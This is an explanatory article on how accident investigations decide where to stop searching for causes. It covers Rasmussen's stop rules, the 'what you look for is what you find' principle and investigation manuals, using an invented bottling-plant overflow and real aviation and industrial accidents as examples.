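# Stop rules and "what you look for is what you find" in accident investigation

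## How an accident investigation is set up and limited

An accident investigation is an inquiry into what happened in an accident, why it happened and how to keep it from happening again. Companies, regulators and specialised government agencies investigate plane crashes, chemical releases, reactor faults and injuries at work. Every cause investigators find has causes of its own, so they must stop searching somewhere. They can also follow only some of the leads they have.

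A stop rule is the criterion, usually unstated, that investigators use to decide when to stop searching backward for causes. Jens Rasmussen called such rules pragmatic in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*. "What you look for is what you find" is the principle that the causes investigators find reflect their assumptions about accidents. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) set it out in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a study of eight investigation manuals.

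### Ordering the inquiry and setting its scope

The commissioning body is the party that orders an accident investigation and sets or agrees what it may examine. It can be a factory manager, a head office, a regulator or a minister. In civil aviation, a permanent national agency, independent of the regulator, decides how far to take an inquiry. In many other industries, an official or manager appoints a team for each investigation.

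The U.S. Department of Energy's *Accident Investigations* (2025), an order for sites under its Office of Nuclear Energy, sets out how an investigation board is appointed. An "appointing official", normally the Assistant Secretary for Nuclear Energy, compares the accident with a list of criteria that includes a death, a hospital stay of more than five days and damage of $20 million or more to federal property. The official also considers how much the department could learn. If the official decides on an investigation, he or she appoints a board within three days of the accident, in a letter that names the members, gives a completion date and specifies the scope.

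Scope means the questions, dates, systems and people that an investigation may examine. A narrow scope can rule out a cause before anyone interviews a witness. The order partly protects against this by requiring the board to look at management systems as well as the accident itself, and by allowing it to investigate the department's own management "up to and beyond the level of the Appointing Official". But the board reports only to that official, and its report becomes final only when the official accepts that it has met the scope. A board member who disagrees can add a minority opinion.

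The purpose of an inquiry also affects how far it goes. OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency, lists preventing similar accidents, criminal prosecution and liability for compensation among the possible purposes. In *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2004) argued that investigators looking for blame often stop once they find someone or something suitable to blame. She had examined recent aerospace accidents involving software, and most of the official reports blamed somebody, usually the operators, without explaining why the operators had made their errors.

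### Choosing a team and gathering evidence

A Department of Energy board has a chairperson and three to six members, at least one of them a trained accident investigator. Members must be independent of the managers who run or oversee the site. The order also sets, before the board has gathered any facts, the techniques it must use: a chart of events and causal factors, an analysis of the barriers that should have stopped the accident, and a comparison with what normally happens.

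The *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood and Allford, 2025), a guide from the European Commission's research centre, recommends mixed teams that include front-line workers, who know how the work is really done. It also warns that people close to an accident are unlikely to judge it objectively, although they can supply good evidence.

Investigators get their evidence from what they see at the scene, what they read and what people tell them. This evidence degrades quickly because scenes change, paper goes missing and memories fade. Wood and Allford point out that investigators can often establish the state of a valve or the hours on a work roster with confidence, but find it much harder to show what an operator believed or expected at the time. A team that accepts only hard facts may leave those beliefs and expectations out.

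Limited access to people and documents also biases an investigation. Underwood and Waterson (2013), whose guide *Accident Analysis Models and Methods* draws on a literature review and interviews with 42 safety professionals, note that an investigator may be unable to question senior managers or obtain a supplier's confidential documents. The investigator will then tend to have less evidence about senior managers and suppliers than about the control room, whatever part they played in the accident.

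### Tracing causes backwards: an invented accident

Suppose that one night, at a small bottling plant, a tank of hot cleaning fluid overflows and burns a worker standing below it. An investigator starts with the overflow and keeps asking why.

1. The tank overflowed because the night operator did not close the filling valve in time.
2. She did not close it because she was tending another machine and waiting for the tank's high-level alarm, which stayed silent.
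3. The alarm stayed silent because dried residue had jammed its float.
4. The residue had built up because nobody had cleaned or tested the float for fourteen months.
5. Nobody had tested it because the plant had cut its maintenance crew from four people to two, and those two spent their time on urgent repairs.
6. The plant had cut the crew because head office had reduced its budget by a fifth.

The sixth answer need not be the last. Head office may have cut the budget because it lost a large customer, who may have left because a competitor was cheaper, and so on into the economics of bottling. Each answer also raises side questions, such as why one operator was looking after two machines, why the tank had no automatic cut-off, and why the manufacturer chose a float that residue could jam. An investigator could follow these questions indefinitely, but an investigation has a completion date.

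The valve and the silent alarm are near causes, close to the accident in time and place. The budget is a remote cause, as design choices and regulation often are. The missed tests fall between the two because the neglect happened at the tank but lasted more than a year.

According to Leveson, a chain of causes has no well-defined start and the choice of where to end it is subjective, so the label "root cause" depends on the analyst's stopping rule. For example, the Department of Energy defines root causes as the causal factors that, if corrected, would prevent the accident from happening again. At the bottling plant, a clean float, a larger crew, or an operator with only one machine to watch would each have prevented the overflow. Since the definition doesn't single out one of these, the board must judge what somebody could correct.

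Correcting only the nearest cause may not prevent another accident. Leveson's example is the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. A worker washing pipes had left out a disk, but the company had already shut off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. Leveson argued that something else would have set off a disaster if the disk had been in place. Nobody can prove such a claim about a single event, but a similar leak at the plant the year before makes it more believable.

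Some organisations decide how deep an investigation will go before it starts. Wood and Allford base the depth on estimates of how likely the accident is to recur and how serious its consequences were or could have been. The depth then determines who investigates and which causes the investigators can expect to find.

| Depth | Who investigates | Immediate causes (plant, substances, people) | Planning, risk assessment | Organisation, monitoring, review | Policy, allocation of resources |
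|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The unit | Yes | Maybe | – | – |
| Low | The section | Yes | Yes | Maybe | – |
| Medium | The organisation, on site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
| High | A team from the wider organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the bottling company rated the burn as serious and a repeat as possible, the table would prescribe a medium investigation, which might or might not reach the budget. The company would have chosen that level before anyone knew whether the budget mattered. Wood and Allford add, judging from long practice rather than a count, that most investigations go no deeper than the safety management system, meaning the site's own arrangements for planning and checking safe work. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) records a similar complaint from regulators in several countries, who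 say organisations need more rigorous analyses that uncover underlying causes.

### From causes to remedial actions

A remedial action is a change recommended or made to prevent the accident from recurring. Department of Energy boards must tie every root or contributing cause to a "judgment of need", their term for an improvement in management, safeguards or working practice. A cause with no corresponding improvement is hard to include in such a report. The appointing official closes the investigation only after checking that the sites have carried out their corrective plans.

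Practicality also affects the choice of measures. OSHwiki describes a ten-step Finnish procedure for ordinary workplace accidents, in which a working group chooses the best and most realistic measures, names a person responsible and sets a schedule. In the overflow example, the group would readily accept a monthly float test, but it might quickly reject as unrealistic a demand that head office restore the budget.

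In *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) count carrying out recommendations and evaluating their effects as parts of the investigation. Most of the methods they surveyed covered the analysis but little or nothing of what came before or after it.

### Accident models

An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. People often hold one without choosing it. *What is Your Accident Model?*, a chapter of Sidney Dekker's *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, describes the model as a shared and often unspoken understanding that determines where people look for causes. A method is a procedure for applying a model to a particular accident. Underwood and Waterson put the number of models and methods well above 100, but most writers sort them into three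 families.

**Simple chain-of-events models** treat an accident as a row of events, each causing the next. The best known is the domino model, which the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich published in 1931. In these models, removing the first event, the root cause, should prevent the accident from recurring. At the bottling plant, the investigator asks which event started the sequence and will probably settle on the open valve or the jammed float. The numbered list above makes the accident look like a single chain of events because it came from a single line of questions.

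In **complex linear** models, several chains of events and hidden conditions combine to produce the accident. In the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, each defence is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Underwood and Waterson call this family "epidemiological" because the hidden conditions resemble dormant germs in a body. An investigator using such a model asks which defences should have stopped the overflow, what was wrong with each, and which earlier decisions weakened them. The investigator then finds the missing cut-off and the thinly staffed night shift as well as the float.

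**Systemic models** explain accidents by interactions and feedback across a whole system. People at every level act in ways that make sense to them, but together their actions create a danger that nobody corrects. Leveson's own model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem, and investigators using it look for the reasons the existing controls failed to keep the system within safe limits. At the plant, the investigator would ask how the danger could grow unnoticed. The alarm had always worked, so operators came to rely on it and left the tank alone. With no overflows reported, managers saw no harm in the smaller crew, and head office concluded that the cut was safe. The investigator would then ask who could have learned that the tests had stopped, and why the people who set the budget never found out.

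Researchers dispute the border between the last two families. Underwood and Waterson call the difference subtle, because Reason's later version of his model accepts that long-standing organisational conditions can cause an accident without a new front-line error. Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, defended the Swiss cheese model against its critics and argued that it remains relevant partly because it is systemic. But Underwood and Waterson also cite several comparisons in which systemic methods explained the whole system's behaviour in more depth. Systemic methods take more time and expertise, and few practitioners had adopted them by 2013.

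### Two claims, and what would test them

One claim is that investigators stop searching for practical reasons, usually unstated, and not because they have run out of causes. The other is that their accident model steers them towards some causes and away from others. Suppose two teams study the overflow. If both follow the maintenance branch, but one stops at the missed tests while the other carries on to the budget, they differ in where they stopped. If one traces the float back to the maintenance budget while the other traces it just as far into the manufacturer's design office, they differ in the direction they searched.

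Leveson gives a real example of the second kind of difference. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer, which turned the aircraft towards a different beacon, Romeo, and towards the mountains. Nobody disputes those facts, but Leveson listed seven explanations of the step from the request to the wrong entry. Three concern the crew and their training: the captain skipped a check with the other pilot, the pilot did not verify the new course, and the airline had not warned crews about duplicate codes. Three others are the mismatch between chart and computer, the computer's display, and the chart supplier's failure to tell airlines about the mismatch. The last is the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. She argued that each is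 a plausible and complete explanation of that step, so choosing one may reveal more about the person choosing than about the crash. Her list shows that there is a choice of explanations, but not that an accident model determines which one is chosen, since an airline's lawyer and a pilots' union would also choose differently.

The claim that investigators stop for practical, unstated reasons is supported if they end their searches when they run out of time, access or available remedies, and give no other reason. The best evidence would be that a team stopped at a different point when only its deadline or authority changed. The claim would be weakened if teams with very different resources all stopped at the same cause, or if investigators stopped for a reason based on the accident itself, such as proof that an earlier event made no difference. A written rule like Wood and Allford's table counts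 only against the claim that the criterion is unstated, since the criterion is still practical.

The weak form of the claim about direction is hard to deny. Hollnagel and Speziali held that nobody can begin an investigation with a completely open mind, and Herrera and Woltjer (2010), in *Comparing a multi-linear (STEP) and systemic (FRAM) method for accident analysis*, start from the premise that models and methods affect what investigators look for, find and recommend. The stronger form, that a model can keep investigators from finding causes they would otherwise have found, needs better evidence. If the stronger form is true, people with the same facts but different models should identify different causes, and their models should predict the differences. It would count against the claim if they identified the same causes anyway, or if investigators regularly reported causes that don't fit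 their model.

A match between model and findings is weak evidence by itself that the model shaped the findings, because the model may not have come first. Underwood and Waterson found that people worried about legal liability may pick a method that makes it easy to single out one root cause. In such cases, the worry leads to both the method and the finding. Ludwig Benner, who rated the models and methods of US government agencies in 1985, had expected each agency's model to determine its method. According to Hollnagel and Speziali, he found that it did in some cases, but in others the method determined the model, or a traditional form of analysis determined both.

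Outside a laboratory, the clearest test of "what you look for is what you find" would be several independent investigations of the same accident. Hollnagel and Speziali say these are very unusual, and that even when they exist there is no obvious independent standard for rating their findings. Two reports that disagree can therefore support the principle without showing which one has the right causes.

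## Rasmussen's theory: why a search for causes stops where it does

In 1990 the Royal Society in London published *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had worked on industrial safety at Risø National Laboratory for decades. Inquiries into major accidents kept concluding that people, most often the operators on duty, had made errors. Rasmussen thought this came partly from how people explain events, and especially from where they stop asking why.

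### The short-circuit and the house fire

Activity in a factory is continuous, so anyone who wants to explain it must first divide it into events, such as "the alarm failed" or "the tank overflowed". Rasmussen argued that people recognise these events by their likeness to typical examples, without checking them against a definition. A statement that one event caused another therefore connects two familiar types of event and leaves out most of what happened on the day.

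He took his example, a short-circuit that sets a house on fire, from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) asks what fire experts mean when they name the short-circuit as the cause. They don't mean that it was necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one too. They also don't mean that it was sufficient, because the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place.

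Write A for the short-circuit, B for the flammable material and not-C for the absence of a sprinkler. A, B and not-C together are enough for a fire, and none of them is superfluous. Other combinations, say D, E and F, would also have been enough. The full condition for the fire is then:

(A and B and not-C) or (D and E and F) or …

The short-circuit is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Mackie called this an INUS condition, after the initials. The flammable material and the missing sprinkler are INUS conditions too, so the definition gives the experts no reason to name the short-circuit instead of either of them.

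Part of the reason is what Mackie called the causal field, the background that people take as given when they ask a question. Someone who asks "What causes influenza?" may want to know why some people catch the disease and others do not. They may instead want to know why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill, in which case the virus is part of the background and cannot be the answer.

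Rasmussen argued that this background depends on the audience. People who live in wooden houses with exposed wiring will readily accept that a short-circuit caused the fire. People who live mostly in brick houses will want to know why no fuse blew and how the fire spread from the wire to the building. The person explaining must then break the story into smaller events and look for something unusual, perhaps a heap of flammable material beside the wiring, while leaving normal conditions unmentioned. They can stop when the listeners recognise every step. Logic cannot end the process sooner, because a doubter can always point to short-circuits that burned nothing. Two honest investigators writing for different readers could therefore stop at different depths and both give an adequate explanation.

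### Three ways a search ends

According to Rasmussen, people who trace an accident backwards accept an event as its cause, and stop, in one of three situations:

- they cannot follow the path any further because information is missing;
- they reach a familiar, abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation;
- they reach an event for which a cure is available.

Many searches for causes end at an operator partly because investigators lack information about what the operator believed, which is harder to establish than the state of a valve. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, credits Rasmussen with suggesting that searches often end there because it is hard to continue backwards "through" a human being.

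Familiarity also tends to stop the search at human error. Everybody knows that people make mistakes, so "human error" satisfies most audiences, and investigators can usually find one. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, observed that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. After an accident, investigators can easily find somebody who broke a formal rule by following established practice, and who may have broken the same rule every day before without an accident.

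The idea that people look for something abnormal resembles one in legal theory. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that in ordinary life people count a factor as a cause, rather than a condition, only if it is a voluntary act or something abnormal from the inquirer's point of view. In one of their examples, a peasant blames a famine in India on drought, while a world food authority blames the government for not building up reserves. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, accepted that the choice of cause varies with the inquirer's interests but denied that abnormality explains why, since the drought would still explain the famine if droughts came every year. His objection counts against including abnormality in the definition of a cause, but it counts less against Rasmussen, who was describing what makes people content to stop searching.

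Rasmussen argued from examples and long experience, and did not count how often real investigations ended in each of the three ways he described. The three also overlap. An investigator may stop at a worn-out seal because worn seals are familiar, because a new one costs very little, or both, and the finished report will seldom show which.

### Three aims, each with its own stop rule

Rasmussen held that the stop rule depends on whether the analysis aims to explain the accident, allocate responsibility for it or improve the system.

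To explain an accident, analysts search until they find a cause familiar to them. They accept a failed component as the cause if components of that type commonly fail in that way. They search further if the consequences were so bad that the designer should have chosen a better component, or if a reasonably alert and well-trained operator could have stopped the damage. They then attribute the accident to a design error or an operator error.

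**To allocate responsibility**, analysts keep searching until they find a person who made an error and was "in power of control" of his or her acts. Lipton recounts a case from Hart and Honoré that illustrates a legal version of this rule. A man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. As the flames are about to die, a second man, acting on his own, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré name the second man's act as the cause, although there would have been no fire without the first man's cigarette.

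**To improve** the system, analysts continue until they reach something they know an effective cure for. They don't need to look for a root cause, because breaking any link in the sequence would have prevented the accident. They also have reason to examine normal activities, because a company can often prevent an accident by changing something that nobody did wrong. Analysts with the other two aims tend to leave these activities out.

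An inquiry that mixes these aims has no single place to stop. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical engineering, separates two of them. Its *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015) covers techniques for finding causes and excludes responsibility and liability. In *Root Cause Analysis* (2012), Peter Ladkin, a specialist in causal analysis at the University of Bielefeld, objected to an older definition in the commission's vocabulary that made removing the cause the sole purpose of the analysis. He argued that nobody can remove something that has already happened, and that some investigations exist mainly to distribute responsibility, which victims and their relatives consider just as important.

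### Power of control and the missing managers

The law traditionally excuses people whose acts are involuntary, for instance because somebody physically forced them or they had an epileptic seizure. Rasmussen thought this too narrow. How operators respond to an unfamiliar event depends heavily on habits from their normal work, and the people who plan and manage that work shape those habits. An operator with a minute to react may have very little control even while conscious and unforced.

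Managers and planners usually make their decisions deliberately, with time to consult others. Rasmussen gave two reasons why an analysis of causes tends to miss these decisions. First, they are normal events, and an accident analysis normally records abnormal ones. Second, they lie on side branches of the causal tree. A manager's decision sets the conditions for an accident, often long before it happens, but is not part of the sequence of events that ends in the injury. An investigator who follows that sequence backwards goes from one operator action to the next and may never reach the decision.

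Rasmussen later used the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. His diagram of the causes includes the ship's stability, extra equipment, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, berths at two ports, time pressure and the crew's working patterns. People in separate departments and organisations had made the decisions behind these conditions at different times, each trying to save money or effort locally. None of them could see how the others' decisions had weakened the ship's defences, and once those defences were weakened, one person's act was enough to trigger the accident.

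This example complicates his point about control, because a manager may be free to choose and still not know what effect the choice will have when combined with other people's choices. Rasmussen's argument therefore supports investigating managers' decisions more clearly than it supports blaming managers instead of operators. In a 1991 book chapter, he wrote that depending on a pragmatic stop rule has ethical and legal implications as well as theoretical ones.

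### Four people at the bottling plant

Rasmussen remarked that an operator, a supervisor, a designer and a judge would probably reach different conclusions about the same accident, because which causes seem familiar and curable depends on a person's role. In the bottling plant overflow, they might stop at different points in the chain that led back from a busy night operator to a jammed float, missed tests, a smaller crew and a budget cut.

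| Who asks | What this person wants to know | Probable stopping point | Why the search ends there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What went wrong that night? | The jammed float | The alarm had always worked, so its silence was the abnormal event |
| Supervisor | What can I change at this site? | The missed tests | A monthly test is a cure the supervisor can order |
| Designer | What should the equipment have withstood? | A float that residue can jam, with no automatic cut-off | Plants often skip tests, and a better design would allow for it |
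| Judge | Who must answer for the burn? | The operator, or whoever let the tests lapse | The judge needs a person who erred and had power of control |

All four have found something without which the worker would not have been burned. The judge's answer depends on how much control an operator with two machines actually had. A judge who accepts only physical compulsion as an excuse will end the search with the operator, while one who also considers what she could reasonably have noticed will go on to whoever allowed the tests to stop.

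None of the four traces the accident back to the budget. The operator and the supervisor see it as part of how the company runs, and neither can change it. The designer has no reason to ask about it, and the judge would have to treat an ordinary saving as an error. The two remaining mechanics might well start with the budget, since they remember when the company employed four mechanics.

### Looking for improvements instead of causes

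Rasmussen had already worked on the problem with the French psychologist Jacques Leplat. Leplat and Rasmussen (1984) wrote in *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents* that how far back to trace causes is a matter of practical judgement and depends on the purpose of the analysis. If analysts find a failed component that is easy to replace, they typically call it the cause and stop, unless special circumstances lead them to examine its design or manufacture.

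They proposed looking for points where a change would help, instead of for causes. They used the variation tree, a French method in which the analyst lists everything that departed from normal work and joins the items with arrows. An arrow from X to Y means that Y would not have occurred without X. If two arrows lead to Y, both earlier items were needed.

In their example, a lorry driver's usual vehicle has broken down, so he takes an unfamiliar replacement, which has bad brakes. Workers overload it. Repairs have closed his normal road, and the detour has an unexpectedly steep slope. He loses control at a bend, hits a wall and is badly injured.

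Leplat and Rasmussen asked at each of the tree's twelve points what could cancel it or break the path to the next. For the overload, they suggested an alarm or an easy way to read the weight, and said that analysts must also consider driving schedules, pay and supervision. For the brakes, they suggested wear alarms, regular inspection and a reorganised maintenance department. Their other ideas included safety belts and real practice in emergencies, since skilled drivers act largely by habit and verbal instruction does little for them.

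The same reasoning about habit shifts the analysis away from the driver, because people carrying out a practised routine are hardly deciding anything and telling them to be careful has little effect. Leplat and Rasmussen advised finding someone, often a planner or designer, who does think consciously about the matter and whose decision can change. Rasmussen later described such people as having more power of control. An investigator whose aim is improvement therefore has a practical reason to trace causes back to them, even without wanting to assign blame.

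Leplat and Rasmussen's method also has a stop rule. Three of the twelve points concern the road, and they dropped these because road conditions "do not lend themselves to control in the present context", though they did wonder about a sign to warn of the slope. A highway authority analysing the same crash would probably have kept the points about the road and paid less attention to the haulage company's pay policy.

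Another difficulty they saw was that anyone can think of many changes that would have prevented one particular accident. Their remedy was to lay the trees of similar accidents over one another and keep the changes that would have helped repeatedly. For this to work, analysts must trace every accident back to the same stage, so they need to agree on a stop rule in advance. The 1984 paper was an outline, and they said the method needed further development before anyone could judge its practical value.

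### Leveson on the choice of events

Leveson repeats Rasmussen's three reasons for stopping and adds that people may also settle on a root cause because it is politically acceptable. They may leave out other explanations, or not examine them closely, because those would embarrass the organisation or its contractors.

She also quotes a draft NASA procedure that defined a root cause as the first act or omission along the chain that policy, practice, procedure or individual compliance could have controlled. This definition makes Rasmussen's stopping condition, "a cure is available", an explicit rule.

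Her example of an omitted event comes from the 1994 shooting down of a U.S. Army helicopter by American forces over northern Iraq. The official report stated that the helicopter pilots had not changed to the radio frequency required in the no-fly zone, which made them look partly at fault. An independent account added that the American commander had exempted helicopters from that rule to deal with a different safety problem, so the pilots were following orders. The exemption, one step further back in the chain of events, is exactly the kind of deliberate decision by a superior that Rasmussen said would be left out.

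Where a search for causes stops can affect whether an accident happens again. In June 1972, a cargo door opened on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor collapsed and damaged the control cables running through it, but the pilot landed the plane. Government investigators and engineers at a subcontractor recommended changes to the aircraft's design. According to Leveson, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, attributed the incident entirely to the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. But a badly closed door could look properly closed from outside, and the cockpit warning could fail. In March 1974, the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed in the same way, and 346 people died.

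Whether a factor is called a cause can affect whether it gets fixed. Incidents before the April 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300 at Nagoya, which killed 264 people, had exposed a problem with the flight control computers. Leveson writes that nobody had called the problem a "cause" of those incidents, so the bulletin only recommended modifying the computers. China Airlines put the work off until the computers next needed repair.

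Leveson selected these accidents because the neglected factor caused trouble again. They prove that ending the search for causes early can be deadly, but they cannot show how often it is, because cases where the neglected factor caused no further trouble were left out. Her evidence for a political motive is also stronger in some cases than in others. A manufacturer had an obvious interest in blaming a baggage handler, but she says only that the reasons for the Nagoya label were "perhaps" partly political.

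### Can a counterfactual test say where to stop?

If investigators could settle objectively whether one event was necessary for another, it might seem that the causes they find need not depend on their audience or aims. Ladkin's method, Why-Because Analysis, is built around a test of this kind, called the Counterfactual Test. As Ladkin describes it, the analyst asks whether B would still have happened if A had not, in a world otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. If not, A is a "necessary causal factor" of B, and the analyst draws an arrow from A to B, building up a graph of the accident.

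Rasmussen did not object to such a test, since the arrows in his and Leplat's variation tree have the same meaning. His claims concern which of the many necessary factors people record, and which of those they call causes. Even if an investigator stops at the jammed float, it is still true that a working alarm would have warned the operator.

Some evidence suggests that different people identify the same causal links. Ladkin (2005), in *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs*, compared two graphs that first-semester students had made from one newspaper article about an accident in Afghanistan. An American soldier had changed the battery in a satellite positioning device, unaware that it would restart showing its own location. He passed those coordinates to a bomber, and the bomb killed three American soldiers. The graphs had 18 and 19 items, of which 12 were obviously identical. After Ladkin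 had standardised the wording, corrected some causal mistakes and removed items that reflected different stopping points, the two graphs were almost the same.

This supports the objectivity of the arrows, although two graphs drawn from a single article are a small test. It also supports Rasmussen's theory. Only one student had asked why the soldier changed the battery, and answered that the old one had died. Only one had recorded that the soldiers were working under stress. Ladkin had to remove the dead battery and the stress to make the graphs match, because the method "prescribes no stopping rules". He added that researchers had not agreed on which stopping rules were valid, and called "stop when one discovers pilot error" the most notorious.

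Why-Because Analysis has a second test, for completeness. The analyst asks whether at least one of the causes found so far would have been absent if the event had not happened. Suppose an analyst at the bottling plant has listed only the open valve as the cause of the overflow. An automatic cut-off could have prevented the overflow even with the valve open, so the list is incomplete and the analyst must add the lack of a cut-off.

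The completeness test thus widens an investigation at each step but does not set the number of steps. Every item at the outer edge of a graph has causes of its own, so an analyst who applied the test to those items as well would never finish the graph. Ladkin therefore defines a root cause as a necessary causal factor with no predecessor "under the application of the stopping rule", and describes the method as objective "relative to the stopping rule". Some other methods set a stopping point by convention. Ladkin notes that in one method used by German nuclear plants, the analysis counts as adequate when the investigators have answered a checklist.

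A counterfactual test can still end a branch for a reason based on the accident itself rather than on anyone's aims or authority. If old records showed that the four-person maintenance crew had never tested the float either, the smaller crew would have made no difference, and the budget would drop out of that branch. But if the test confirms that the budget mattered, it gives no reason to stop there rather than go on to the lost customer.

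The test also counts too many things as causes. Lipton discusses a driver who speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed and then collides with a lorry at a junction. Without the earlier speeding he would have reached the junction at another moment and missed the lorry, so the speeding passes the test, though hardly anyone would call it a cause. Lipton proposed that a cause must also make its effect more likely, which the earlier speeding did not. This condition would rule out many coincidences of timing, but the float, the crew and the budget would all still pass.

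A test also cannot examine facts that nobody has collected. Gerdsmeier, Ladkin and Loer (1997) drew a graph of the 1995 crash near Cali, for which Leveson had listed seven explanations of one wrong computer entry. The graph contains 59 events and states, all taken from the official accident report, so it has the same limits as the original investigation. A formal check can still be valuable within such limits. In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer checked the official "probable cause" of the 1979 crash of a DC-10 in Chicago and found that it omitted a fact contained in the body of the same report.

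### Relative to a purpose, or arbitrary

Leveson calls the choice of a first event "arbitrary", while Rasmussen called the stop rules pragmatic and subjective. A choice made for a purpose can be judged by whether it serves that purpose. If McDonnell Douglas wanted to prevent another floor collapse, it was a mistake to stop at the baggage handler, and the evidence for that was available in 1972. Leveson would have no grounds for criticising the choice if it were really arbitrary, because there would be no reason to prefer another.

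In the same way, the peasant and the food authority can both be right about the famine. They disagree only if they are answering the same question, such as what the government should do before the next drought.

A purpose seldom picks out a single event, however, because several corrections would have prevented the overflow. It is still reasonable to choose between them on cost or reliability, but calling whatever the chosen one corrects *the* cause adds no information and, as at Nagoya, creates a risk that people will neglect the rest.

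Whether a cure is available also depends on who would have to provide it. A plant manager and a head-office director may both sincerely want to prevent another overflow. The manager stops at the float test because a manager can't restore the budget. The director could restore it, and could also ask whether the company's other plants have dropped their tests. Each stopping point is reasonable for the person who chose it, but if the company asks only the manager, any jammed floats at the other plants will go unnoticed.

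Ladkin defines a stopping rule as "a reasoned and explicit means" of deciding which factors count as root causes. Rasmussen described rules that people follow mostly without stating them, so Ladkin's definition is better read as advice than as a description of practice. If the bottling company's report began by stating that it traced each branch back to the last decision the plant manager could change, a reader at head office would know that the report left out the budget, and why.

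## What investigation manuals tell investigators to look for

An investigation manual sets out in advance which facts a team should collect, how to sort them and what to report. Anyone who writes one relies on an accident model. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) has noted that the models behind investigation methods are "rarely visible or explicitly recognised". But manuals put them in writing, so researchers can compare them.

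### Eight manuals, one kind of model

*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, the 2009 study of eight manuals, came out of a Swedish research project that began in 2006. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel compared the manuals on how factors combine to cause or prevent an accident, which factors investigators should consider, and which activities make up an investigation.

All eight manuals used complex linear models, a family that includes the Swiss cheese model. The factors were generally human, technological, organisational and informational. In the bottling plant overflow, these might be the operator with two machines to watch, the jammed float, the smaller maintenance crew and the lack of any record that the tests had stopped.

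*Olycksutredning och sedan* ("Accident investigation, and then?"; Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2012), a later report from the same project, called the approach modern and broad. Investigators first ask what chance people had of acting correctly, given these four kinds of factor. They then ask how the factors arose, for example through decisions higher up in the organisation. Rasmussen had warned that an investigator who follows the sequence of events may never reach a manager's decision. With this approach, investigators look for such decisions deliberately.

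According to Lundberg and colleagues, the manuals gave strong support for analysis and report writing, but weaker and more varied support for designing, introducing and following up remedial actions.

### What one set of categories includes and omits

The MTO method, which Swedish nuclear plants have used since the 1990s, shows how categories guide a search. MTO stands for the Swedish words for human, technology and organisation, and Rollenhagen wrote an introduction to the method in 1995. According to Hollnagel and Speziali, investigators draw a diagram of events and their causes, compare what happened with normal practice, and identify the technical, human or organisational barriers that failed or were missing. The U.S. Department of Energy requires its investigation boards to use much the same three techniques.

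Örebro University in Sweden explains how to draw the diagram in its guidance on this type of analysis. Each step of the accident gets a numbered rectangle containing a verb, such as "walking" or "falling". Investigators then ask why each step happened and put the causes in ovals, before they look for organisational shortfalls.

At the bottling plant, an MTO investigation would give a much fuller account than "operator error". The rectangles would show the operator opening the valve, leaving for the other machine and not returning before the tank overflowed. The ovals would include the jammed float and her second machine. The comparison with normal practice would reveal the fourteen months without a test, and the analysis of barriers the missing automatic cut-off. MTO investigators also ask what the organisation could have done earlier to prevent the accident, which could well lead them to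 the cut in the maintenance crew.

It would probably still leave some things out. Hollnagel and Speziali write that MTO tends to treat causal factors one by one rather than in a larger context. The diagram has places for the smaller crew and the untested float, but no obvious place for the way each quiet month persuaded managers that the smaller crew was safe, because that was neither a step in the accident nor a broken barrier. The question about "the organisation" also seems to refer to the company that had the accident, so investigators might record the float's poor design as a technical cause without asking how the manufacturer came to choose it.

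Other methods are much narrower. In Accident Evolution and Barrier analysis (AEB), investigators start with a chart of empty boxes in two columns, one for human systems and one for technical systems. They fill the boxes only with errors and failures, then look for barriers that could have stopped the accident between one box and the next. Hollnagel and Speziali conclude that in practice the method can lead only to recommendations to strengthen barriers. An investigator who thought the company should restore its maintenance budget would have trouble fitting that recommendation into the chart.

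HERA, a method for European air traffic control, assumes that human error is the main contributor to accidents. Investigators classify the error, use flowcharts to identify the mental process behind it, and then consider the equipment and working conditions. They can record a badly designed display, but only as context for a human error.

### From the categories to the two principles

The phrase "what you look for is what you find", often abbreviated to WYLFIWYF, is older than the study of the eight manuals. Hollnagel and Speziali credit it to Hollnagel's 2008 book chapter "Investigation as an impediment to learning" and suggest that it applies to searches in general. Cedergren and Petersen's *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (2011) also credits Hollnagel and refers readers to Rasmussen's 1990 paper.

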